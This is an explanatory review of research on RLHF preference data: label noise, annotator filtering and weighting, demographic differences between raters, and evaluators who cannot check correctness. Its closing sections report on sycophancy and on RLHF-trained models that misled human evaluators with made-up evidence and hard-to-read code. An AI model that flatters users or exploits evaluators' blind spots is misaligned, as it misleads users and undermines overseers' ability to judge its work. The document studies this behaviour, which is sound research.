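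Real errors are more concentrated in certain prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. It estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, are noisy. Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers disagreed with each other at about the same rate, so the estimate may include many honest differences of opinion.

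*CleanRM* (2026) proposes using a small set of trusted labels to correct a reward model trained on a much larger noisy set. This could remove the effect of a habit that many labelers share, but only if the people who supply the trusted labels don't have it too.

Accurate labels still matter in subjects such as mathematics, where software can check the answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise, and noise in 20–30% of the data measurably reduced performance. With 50% noise, all the improved algorithms tested did 3.1–7.3% worse than the ordinary method did on clean data.

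### Answers with no opinion behind them

The calculations above assume that careful annotators have a preference to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that often they don't. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political question months apart, their answers were only weakly related on several issues. Many people apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, giving what researchers call non-attitudes.

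Other people form an opinion while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. For example, people make different choices when they read about a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' answers on a spectrum according to how much they reveal about a person's values, from non-attitudes, which reveal nothing, through constructed preferences to genuine preferences, which reveal the most. Other answers are measurement artefacts, caused by a faulty task or an annotator who misread it. The researchers would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct preferences, and repair tasks that produce artefacts. They would train on genuine preferences, including those that conflict.

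The team proposes several tests to tell these apart:

- Show the same item again later. Large changes suggest a non-attitude.
- Reword the item without changing its meaning. Large changes suggest a constructed preference.
- Reverse the order of the two answers. This catches people who choose by position.
- Compare a person's answers to different items about the same value, to see whether they hold a coherent position.

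Annotators with a consistent habit, such as always taking "helpful" to mean "comforting", can pass all of these tests. Such habits do the most damage when many annotators share them.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated items in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers. They found 44 cases where one person gave the same answer from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

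The researchers selected only inconsistent scores, so these cases show that people can score a repeated answer very inconsistently, but not how often they do. Their wider estimates for PRISM vary a lot. The main analysis found inconsistency in 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%), while a robustness check at the same similarity threshold found it in 55% of about 44,000 pairs. More than half of the 136 pairs contained different answers, which a person might reasonably score differently.

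The classification is also a matter of interpretation. The researchers called every inconsistent score for a greeting or similar pleasantry a non-attitude, because they could not think of a real preference anyone might have about it. A careless annotator would produce the same inconsistent scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who pass attention checks are inconsistent too, but passing those checks is weak evidence of care.

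Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording on data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people on Prolific rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They identified three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it.

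Some of these differences may be reasonable. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The two reactor prompts averaged ratings of 80 and 65, which suggests many people saw a real difference between them. On a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

### Do inconsistent annotators change the result?

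Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points, but their appendix supports smaller effects.

They sorted the *PluriHarms* prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and gave each annotator a ratio for each theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of their ratings

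A ratio well below 1 means the person rated prompts on the same theme similarly. Most annotators averaged below 1, and the inconsistent ones did not form a separate cluster. Age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer could not screen for inconsistency in advance.

The researchers then divided the annotators at the median. The more consistent half gave ratings averaging 13.19 points higher than the other half's. If the halves are the same size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

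For the majority judgments, the researchers simulated panels of five annotators, using a rating of 50 as the threshold for harm. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half reversed the result for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and those drawn only from the less consistent half reversed it for 11. The 18.6% figure appears to come from adding the two, but a developer who filters out inconsistent annotators would see only the first 17 reversals.

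Even 11.3% is probably too high for ordinary prompts. Li and colleagues designed 64% of the prompts to fall near the middle of the harm scale, where a small change in the panel can reverse a majority. Panels drawn from a random half of the annotators would also reverse some results, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many.

A more serious problem is that the ratio compares a person's ratings of different prompts. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a request for support to a request for instructions. One annotator rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another rates them all about 90. If both use the whole scale elsewhere, the first will have a ratio near 1, as if they had answered at random, while the second will have a low ratio and look very consistent, even though the first may have read the prompts more carefully. This difference in rating style could also explain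 part of the gap in average ratings, since people who condemn a whole theme will tend to have both low ratios and high ratings.

The general argument holds despite these problems. Someone who scores the same greeting at 10 and 100 has not given a developer a useful preference, whatever the reason. But the evidence does not show that half the annotators are unreliable, or that removing them would improve a model. Ghafouri and colleagues say the effect of filtering on reward models is an open question. The *PluriHarms* annotators rated prompts, so this analysis did not examine choices between two answers.

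### Who gets filtered out?

A developer who removes unusual annotators may lose people with sincere but uncommon views. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested for this problem on two datasets in which earlier researchers had used several kinds of evidence to identify spammers. They compared three methods that judge annotators only by their answers. CrowdTruth and Cohen's kappa rely on agreement with other annotators, while MACE estimates how likely each person is to give the true answer instead of spamming.

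Fleisig and colleagues conclude that it is best to remove fewer than 5% of annotators when filtering out spammers, because removing more moves the average answers away from those of the genuine participants. One dataset they tested, DICES-350, contained safety ratings from 123 people, including 19 spammers, so a filter that removed nobody would have classified 85% of them correctly. The filtering methods kappa and MACE beat that accuracy only when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and did best at 2–4%. On the other dataset, a survey of 207 MTurk workers, no method did better than removing nobody.

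Most spammers gave answers that looked much like everyone else's. The ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, whereas many filters are designed to catch spammers who answer erratically. Someone who always answers "no" will often agree with the majority if "no" is the most common answer, and may pass a filter that removes someone who sincerely disagrees.

The results come from only two datasets, and some of the people labelled as spammers may have been genuine. Still, the results are a strong argument against filtering out half the workforce based on its answers alone.

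Repeating items is a safer way to check annotators, because someone with unusual but settled views would still pass. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15–20 items per annotator. In their example, repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project adds $250 to the cost.

Filtering by agreement is still appropriate when annotators are meant, in Coyne's terms, to extend the developer's own judgment, but not when they are meant to show what a population thinks.

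### Weighting annotators by reliability

A developer can give some annotators less influence instead of removing them. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains one way to do this, which is to add a reliability parameter for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry model. The parameter multiplies the difference in rewards between two answers. It is zero for someone who clicks at random and high for someone who nearly always chooses the answer with the higher reward.

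*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates annotators' reliability from the pattern of agreement among them. The method infers the true preference in each comparison, measures how well each annotator matches those inferences, and uses the results to improve the inferences, repeating until the estimates settle. Comparisons on which reliable annotators agree then count for more in training. With equally reliable annotators and the method's basic settings, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51.

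The researchers tested the method on two public datasets with more than 22,000 comparisons in total. It classed 29% of comparisons as ties in one dataset and 32% in the other, while a simple vote classed 12% as ties in each. The method left the ties out of training, which is probably an improvement where a simple vote would have given a confident label to a near-random choice.

Estimating reliability usually improved the trained models, but often only slightly. On the first dataset, with a common training method called direct preference optimisation, it raised a Llama model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered a Qwen model's from 78.2% to 77.1%. Weighting comparisons by agreement without estimating reliability gave the Llama model 42.5%, slightly worse than ordinary training.

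The largest gains from reliability weighting came where ordinary training had made the model much worse. On the second dataset, a method called SimPO reduced the Llama model's win rate on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, from 31.6% to 12.3%. With reliability weighting, the win rate was 25.6%, still below the original model's, although the weighted model beat the original on a version of the score that corrects for length. Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge, so the gains do not show that people would prefer the new answers. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may respond differently.

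Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has one true preference, which their method infers from the annotators' answers. Suppose 70 of 100 careful annotators prefer blunt answers and 30 prefer gentle ones. The method will tend to treat the preference for blunt answers as the true one and the other 30 people as unreliable. It would also favor the majority if those 70 were merely choosing the longer answer. *NUTMEG* (2025) warns that models of this kind can discard valid minority opinions, and proposes one that reduces noise while keeping genuine disagreement.

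Reliability weighting also requires a record of who made each choice. The second dataset in Huang and colleagues' experiments, HelpSteer2, has no annotator IDs, so they used each label's place in the list as a stand-in. Labels in the same place may come from different people, so the method could not reliably distinguish one consistently careless annotator from several who each made a few mistakes.

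## Whose values does the trained model learn?

Suppose 70% of an annotator pool comes from one group and 30% from another. The first group prefers answer A to answer B 60% of the time, and the second group does so 30% of the time. The pool therefore prefers A in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 51% of comparisons. If the chatbot's users are split evenly between the two groups, they would prefer A only 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 45% of the time. A reward model trained on the pool's choices will score A slightly higher than B, even though the users would prefer B more often.

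A developer who knows each annotator's group can get the correct 45% by reweighting the data, counting each choice from the first group 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 times and each choice from the second 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67 times. Filtering out inconsistent annotators wouldn't help, because nobody in this example is careless.

How much this matters depends on how much real groups differ and whether training passes those differences on to the model. There is plenty of evidence that groups label differently, but much less evidence about the models trained on their labels.

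### How differently do groups label the same text?

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens describe POPQUORN, a set of 45,000 labels from 1,484 people on Prolific. They recruited samples that matched the US population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Black participants rated the same comments 0.29 points higher than White participants, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults. Men's and women's ratings did not differ measurably.

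These differences are less certain than the published p-values imply. The analysis accounted for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some people being more easily offended. It treated 50 ratings from one person much like one rating each from 50 people, so a few unusual raters could make a whole group look different.

Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the comments' original scores. White participants' average ratings correlated with those scores at 0.66, compared with about 0.4 for Black and for Asian participants. The researchers suggest that the original annotators were mostly White. Sample size probably explains part of the gap, because each comment received only about nine ratings. In a sample that mirrors the US, roughly one of the nine would come from a Black participant, and a single rating is much noisier than an average of several.

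Annotators' accuracy varied with their backgrounds even when the questions had right answers. In a reading task with 459 people, those with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those who had only finished high school. Scores also varied by age and race, and Pei and Jurgens note that the racial differences mirror unequal education and economic opportunity in the US. Because these are differences in accuracy, recruiting annotators from each group in proportion to its share of the population would not make the labels correct.

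Safety ratings are closer to what AI developers collect. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked Americans from different backgrounds to rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. After the team removed spammers, 104 raters remained. They called the conversations safe about 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. Everyone rated every conversation, so differences between groups can't come from some groups having seen worse conversations. The paper concludes that some rater traits influence safety ratings more than others, but it gives few effect sizes by group.

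For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. That percentage comes from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so it probably refers to odds. In that case, if a woman had a 50% chance of rating an answer at or above a given toxicity level, a man would have a 45% chance.

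### Small differences and null results

Some researchers have found almost no difference between groups. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had 550 raters judge 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit it to a team with the same worry. For each dilemma, ten people chose the better of two actions, one of which displayed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. People of different ages, genders and nationalities chose that action at similar rates.

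| Source | Judgement | Groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and Jurgens | Offensiveness, from 1 to 5 | Black and White | Black participants 0.29 points higher |
| Pei and Jurgens | Offensiveness, from 1 to 5 | Women and men | None measurable |
| Ali and colleagues | Toxicity | Men and women | Men 18% lower |
| Ali and colleagues | Emotional awareness | Conservatives and liberals | Conservatives 27% higher |
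| Ali and colleagues | Emotional awareness | Black and White | Black participants 44% higher |
| Ali and colleagues | Helpfulness | Ages 51–60 and younger | Older participants 41% lower |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Chose the empathetic action | Men and women | 43% and 41% |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Chose the assertive action | US and England | 49% and 49% |

The averages for the dilemmas could hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose women chose the empathetic action only in the odd-numbered dilemmas and men chose it only in the even-numbered ones. Both groups would choose it 50% of the time but disagree on every dilemma. Taubenfeld and colleagues report averages for each trait but don't compare groups on individual dilemmas. Most of their raters were American or English, and the published breakdown does not cover race or politics. The study is good evidence that none of these groups is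 much more empathetic or assertive overall, but it doesn't show that they want the same advice.

In another null result, *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) grouped people by how they had labelled tweets for sexism and found that gender, age, ethnicity, education and country did not predict which group a person was in. The paper also cites an earlier finding that demographic traits explain only about 8% of the variance in labels for sexism.

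Eight per cent can be enough to matter. Group membership explains about the same share in the example at the start of this section, where correcting the group sizes reverses the majority. The variance between groups there is 0.7 × (0.60 − 0.51)² + 0.3 × (0.30 − 0.51)² = 0.019, and the total variance in choices is 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.25, so group membership explains 7.6% of the total. It is still a poor guide to what any one annotator will choose.

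Testing one trait at a time can also miss differences between raters. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that ratings of chatbot safety did not vary much by race or gender alone, but varied strongly by the two together. Among Asian raters other than South Asians, women reported fewer safety risks than men. Among White and South Asian raters, women reported more. Opposite differences like these can cancel out when all women are compared with all men.

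### Do different people prefer different chatbots?

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people on Prolific in late 2023, born in 75 countries, about their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI. Most then had about six live conversations each with chatbots. In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening message, received answers from up to four of 21 models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. The dataset links every rating to the participant's survey, so other researchers can see whose preferences they are using.

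Participants' backgrounds somewhat influenced what they talked about. Older people, for instance, raised elections and travel more often than younger people. The team tested for links between personal traits and topics, and 11% of the tests were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. So when annotators write their own prompts, the choice of annotators affects which subjects the model trains on, as well as which answers are preferred.

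Model rankings changed by region. One small model from the French company Mistral placed seven positions higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and a small Llama model placed seven positions lower among participants in Asia. Some of this is probably noise, because the rankings of the top ten models also varied a great deal when Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people.

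The team also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Each group picked the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers checked how well other people had rated that model. In the US data, groups of 100 men tended to make worse choices for the population than groups of 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Groups of 100 White people made better choices for the population on average than the representative groups did, but worse choices for people who were not White, a harm that the overall average hides.

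No group's choice could have satisfied everyone, since even the most popular model came first only 45% of the time when people compared models' answers. The simulation also involved choosing among finished models, so it cannot show what a model would learn from each group's ratings.

### How far do the differences reach the model?

Ali and colleagues tested this directly by training separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each pair. They used direct preference optimisation and repeated the training with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the trained models' answers.

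Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White and Black participants' ratings differed by 4.6 points. All three differences were statistically significant, but they did not measurably extend to other qualities. For example, models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ in emotional awareness.

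The choice of raters mattered less than how the researchers combined their ratings. Training on every toxicity rating reduced toxicity by 24 points compared with no training, about seven times the gap between women's and men's ratings. Training on the majority's rating of each answer reduced it by 16 points, and training only on answers all raters agreed on reduced it by four points.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but their models were also trained on different amounts of data. Raters agreed completely on only about 15% of the answers, so the consensus models were trained on very little data. Averaging the ratings, which leaves a single label per answer, still reduced toxicity by 23 points, so the number of labels can't easily explain why majority voting did worse.

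It is harder to say which group's ratings produced the better model. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants had, yet GPT-4o-mini gave lower scores to the models trained on Black participants' ratings. One possible reason is that ratings from people who were already satisfied with the answers changed the models less. Another is that GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness is closer to that of the White participants. Human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time, but they might share that standard. Asking Black and White participants to compare the trained models' answers would help distinguish these explanations.

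A language model used as a judge may reflect some groups' views more than others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models' decisions about harmful content with those of human annotators. On three datasets, the models' decisions were consistently closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. On a fourth dataset, the closest groups varied by model. The models didn't necessarily learn from women in Oceania, since a model can resemble a group that had no part in its training.

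Aroyo and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators' first language, age and education significantly affected the performance of hate-speech detectors, which are simpler systems than chatbots. But these detectors are trained to reproduce people's labels, while a chatbot is trained to write answers that score well.

There is little direct evidence about whose values chatbots learn. Ali and colleagues' experiment shows that a group's ratings can change a model's behaviour by a few points, but it used small models and prompts about gender. Commercial developers train larger models on far more varied data. They may also optimise more strongly for high rewards, which can amplify the effect of a small difference in the labels.

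### When does reweighting fail?

A developer can't reweight choices without knowing who made them. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset does not identify the annotator behind each comparison. Even if a developer later surveyed the whole workforce, it could not tell which choices to count more.

Reweighting also works badly when a group has very few members in the pool. To make Anthropic's 115 general workers match the US population, for example, the company would have had to count the choices of the one Hispanic respondent about 22 times. A common formula estimates how much precision such weights cost:

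effective number of annotators = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If 1,000 annotators are split 700 to 300 between two groups, reweighting them to an even split gives about the same precision as 840 equally weighted people. If they are split 990 to 10, reweighting gives the precision of only about 40 people, because the answers of ten people count for half the result. Reweighting cannot help if a group is missing altogether.

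Matching the population on each trait separately may not be enough. A pool could have the right proportions of women and of Asian people even if most of its Asian raters are men and most of its White raters are women. If the pattern in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* holds, this pool will report too many safety risks, because both groups report more than their counterparts. The developer would need to weight each combination of race and gender, and adding more traits soon leaves very few people in each combination.

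The annotators may also differ from the people they are supposed to represent. Kirk and colleagues recruited only English speakers, and their sample remained disproportionately White, Western and educated. Giving more weight to the answers of an English-speaking Prolific worker in Brazil does not show what Brazilians who speak only Portuguese would prefer.

Annotators can choose only from the answers they are shown, and this is the hardest problem to fix. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a team mainly from Meta gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss". One person might want an answer that draws on faith, and another a secular one. If every answer is secular, the first person's choice shows only which secular answer they dislike least. Counting that choice more heavily won't teach the model to give a religious answer.

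The Meta team found that this is common. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, participants chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to reflect different values. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. Only 15% of four-answer sets generated in the usual way included an answer with traditional values.

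The researchers then asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets that included a traditional answer to 60%. When models were fine-tuned towards particular values, those trained on the usual answers beat the original model only about half the time, while those trained on the more varied answers won about 70–90% of comparisons.

These experiments show that more varied answers make different values easier to learn. But because a language model both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, the experiments do not show what a model would learn from any human group.

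The team used the same method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Each annotator has a code, so researchers can study both disagreement about the same prompt and one person's choices across many prompts. Subsets totalling 2,215 people are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but that doesn't make them representative in other ways, such as education.

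### What are annotators supposed to contribute?

Reweighting assumes that the data should reflect what a population wants. Coyne distinguishes roles in which annotators extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence or have authority, and the assumption suits only some of these. A pool of annotators that is adequate for one role can be inadequate for another.

An in-house trust and safety expert also labelled each of the DICES conversations. The expert and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34% of them. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse was true on 4%.

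If the raters' job was to extend the company's judgment, the crowd missed about 105 unsafe conversations out of 350. The company should then give them clearer instructions or replace those who most often disagree with the expert. The raters' race and age matter only if these affect how well they apply the company's rules. Coyne thinks complaints that such a pool is unrepresentative are misplaced.

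If the crowdworkers' job was to provide evidence about facts, the main problem to look for is a lack of knowledge. A doctor's label on whether a conversation contains false medical information should count for more than the view of the majority or the company's expert, because neither view determines whether the information is false. Diversity among the workers can still help, because people may recognise harms to their own communities that others overlook, but groups need not be represented in proportion to their shares of the population.

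Annotators can also provide evidence about what a community thinks, for instance about which jokes are offensive, and here the expert may be the one whose view is unrepresentative. For this purpose, the DICES pool would have the wrong proportions, because Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and White raters. Equal numbers make the groups easier to compare, but the overall average overstates the views of the smaller groups unless someone reweights it. The developer should also record the size of the split. In the example with two groups, 45% of users prefer A, and recording only that B won would discard their views.

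Even a perfectly representative sample would not be enough to give raters authority. Coyne argues that the designers must also agree to treat the group's decisions as binding, at least to some extent. Reweighting can estimate what the public would have chosen but gives the public no power over the result. Kirk and colleagues raise a related concern about their own participants, who had a say in the data but, like most people who provide feedback, do not usually share in the profits.

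The purpose of the annotation should also affect the question that annotators see. Coyne suggests that "Which best fits company policy?" suits annotators who extend the designers' judgment. Asking whether most people would find an answer offensive suits those who report on a community, and asking whether the system should be able to produce that answer treats them as decision-makers. Under many instructions, annotators just choose the more helpful or harmless answer. One annotator may then apply the company's standard and another their own, which Coyne thinks may partly explain why agreement is often low.

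Unclear purposes can also obscure who is responsible. If a company selects annotators who agree with it and overrules them when they don't, but describes the result as the public's view, the public may appear to share the blame for decisions the company made itself.

Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments for separate questions. For the two answers about ibuprofen, people with medical knowledge would judge the dose, while the company could decide how warm the chatbot should sound. A single choice between the answers mixes these judgments. Collecting them separately would cost more, and the developer would still have to decide how much a reassuring tone should make up for a less accurate dose. Coyne leaves open who should make that decision.

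## What happens when annotators cannot tell whether an answer is correct?

An annotator comparing the two answers about ibuprofen can see at once which is longer and which sounds more certain, but checking the dose takes medical knowledge, or at least time to look it up. Annotators who can't check have to rely on features that often accompany a good answer, such as confidence, detail, a professional tone or agreement with their own beliefs.

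Training can then reward signs such as confidence more than correctness. In a set of pairs where one answer is right and the other wrong, the right answer might be the more confident one half the time. If annotators can check 40% of these pairs and choose the more confident answer in the rest, the right answer wins 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of comparisons, and the more confident answer wins 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 80%. The right answer wins more often than the more confident one only if annotators can check more than half the pairs.

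Sounding confident is also easier for a chatbot to learn than being right. Once training has made wrong answers as confident as right ones, confidence no longer helps anyone tell them apart. Attention checks and agreement rates won't expose this problem, just as they don't expose other habits that annotators share.

### Confidence and unnoticed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much a confident tone hides errors from annotators. They had five chatbots write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or cautious. Prolific workers, all native English speakers with perfect approval ratings, then looked for seven kinds of error. Their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair of answers,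 based on their pay of 60p a pair and a median of more than £13 an hour.

The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves and found far more factual errors than the workers had:

| Tone of the answers | Workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the fewest errors in the answers that had the most. The researchers' figures come from at most about 60 answers for each tone, so the true error rates are uncertain. The team also combined several workers' marks by majority vote, which discards any error that only one worker noticed. But neither problem explains why the workers found fewer errors where the researchers found more.

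Inattention also doesn't explain why a confident tone kept workers from noticing errors. In an earlier round, Hosking and colleagues sometimes slipped in an answer to a different question, and workers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. Workers also tended to mark these answers as factually wrong, although an irrelevant answer can be true. A bad overall impression apparently made them see errors that weren't there.

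When a separate group of workers rated overall quality, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. More assertive answers tended to get higher scores. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, gave more assertive answers than other models at the same rated quality, but the models differed in too many other ways to attribute this to RLHF.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes similar shortcuts among more specialised evaluators, who relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations. They were a small group from one institution, and they felt overwhelmed by the work, so the shortcuts may have come as much from their workload as from their judgment.

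### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether crowdworkers preferred answers that agreed with the user. They used 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, in which Anthropic's crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer they chose. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

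The team then tested whether people could recognise a convincing falsehood. For each of 266 common misconceptions, five crowdworkers chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that endorsed it. The workers could not use the internet or other fact-checking tools. They usually chose the truthful answer, but did so less often as the misconceptions became harder.

This was a hard test, because the researchers generated 4,096 versions of each false answer and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The workers were judging someone else's misconception, so when they chose wrongly, they had probably failed to see through the argument rather than favored an answer that flattered their own beliefs.

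When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat users' mistakes, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. But Claude 2 repeated such mistakes more often as its reinforcement learning progressed. Some sycophancy was present before that stage began, so annotators' comparisons cannot be its only cause.

Later work suggests that annotators' preference for agreement is weaker than this research implied. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated sycophancy from agreement with users who are right by having a language model judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer endorsed them. In HH-RLHF, annotators preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The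 gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous models, and 1.5 points in the five-country Community Alignment dataset.

The preference for the more agreeable answer was often largest where agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and the HH-RLHF workers by 3.4, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. The datasets differ in their annotators, prompts and instructions, so it is hard to say which of these explains the results. Although people do not always reward flattery, a reward model trained on good judgments could still learn to favour agreement in general if the user was right in many of the cases.

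Sycophancy has reached commercial products. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). That episode doesn't show whether paid annotators were responsible.

### Does RLHF teach models to fool their evaluators?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence on this question. It compares how people judged small language models' answers on two tasks, before and after the models were trained with RLHF.

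In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 freelancers from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than most people can read in that time. Evaluators earned $3 for a right decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write their own tests.

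| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model made for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the models' correctness, but evaluators approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Less effort doesn't explain the increase, since the readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. After RLHF, the reading model's answers contained more convincing made-up evidence and fewer contradictions. The programming model's code was harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests even when it was wrong.

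More evaluators would not have solved the problem. Coyne notes that Condorcet's reasoning can justify a majority vote on a factual question. It holds that a majority is more reliable than one person if each person is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half the time. In the first row of the table, evaluators were right 57.1% of the time before RLHF and 41.5% afterwards. If five of them voted independently on equally hard questions, the majority would be right 63% of the time before RLHF and 34% afterwards.

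Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the experiment's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the code cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the texts. The reading model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

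Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with complete texts, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, using the reward model based on Chatbot Arena. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the texts again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. Wen's team told them it had left out the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either, but the original paper does not mention it.

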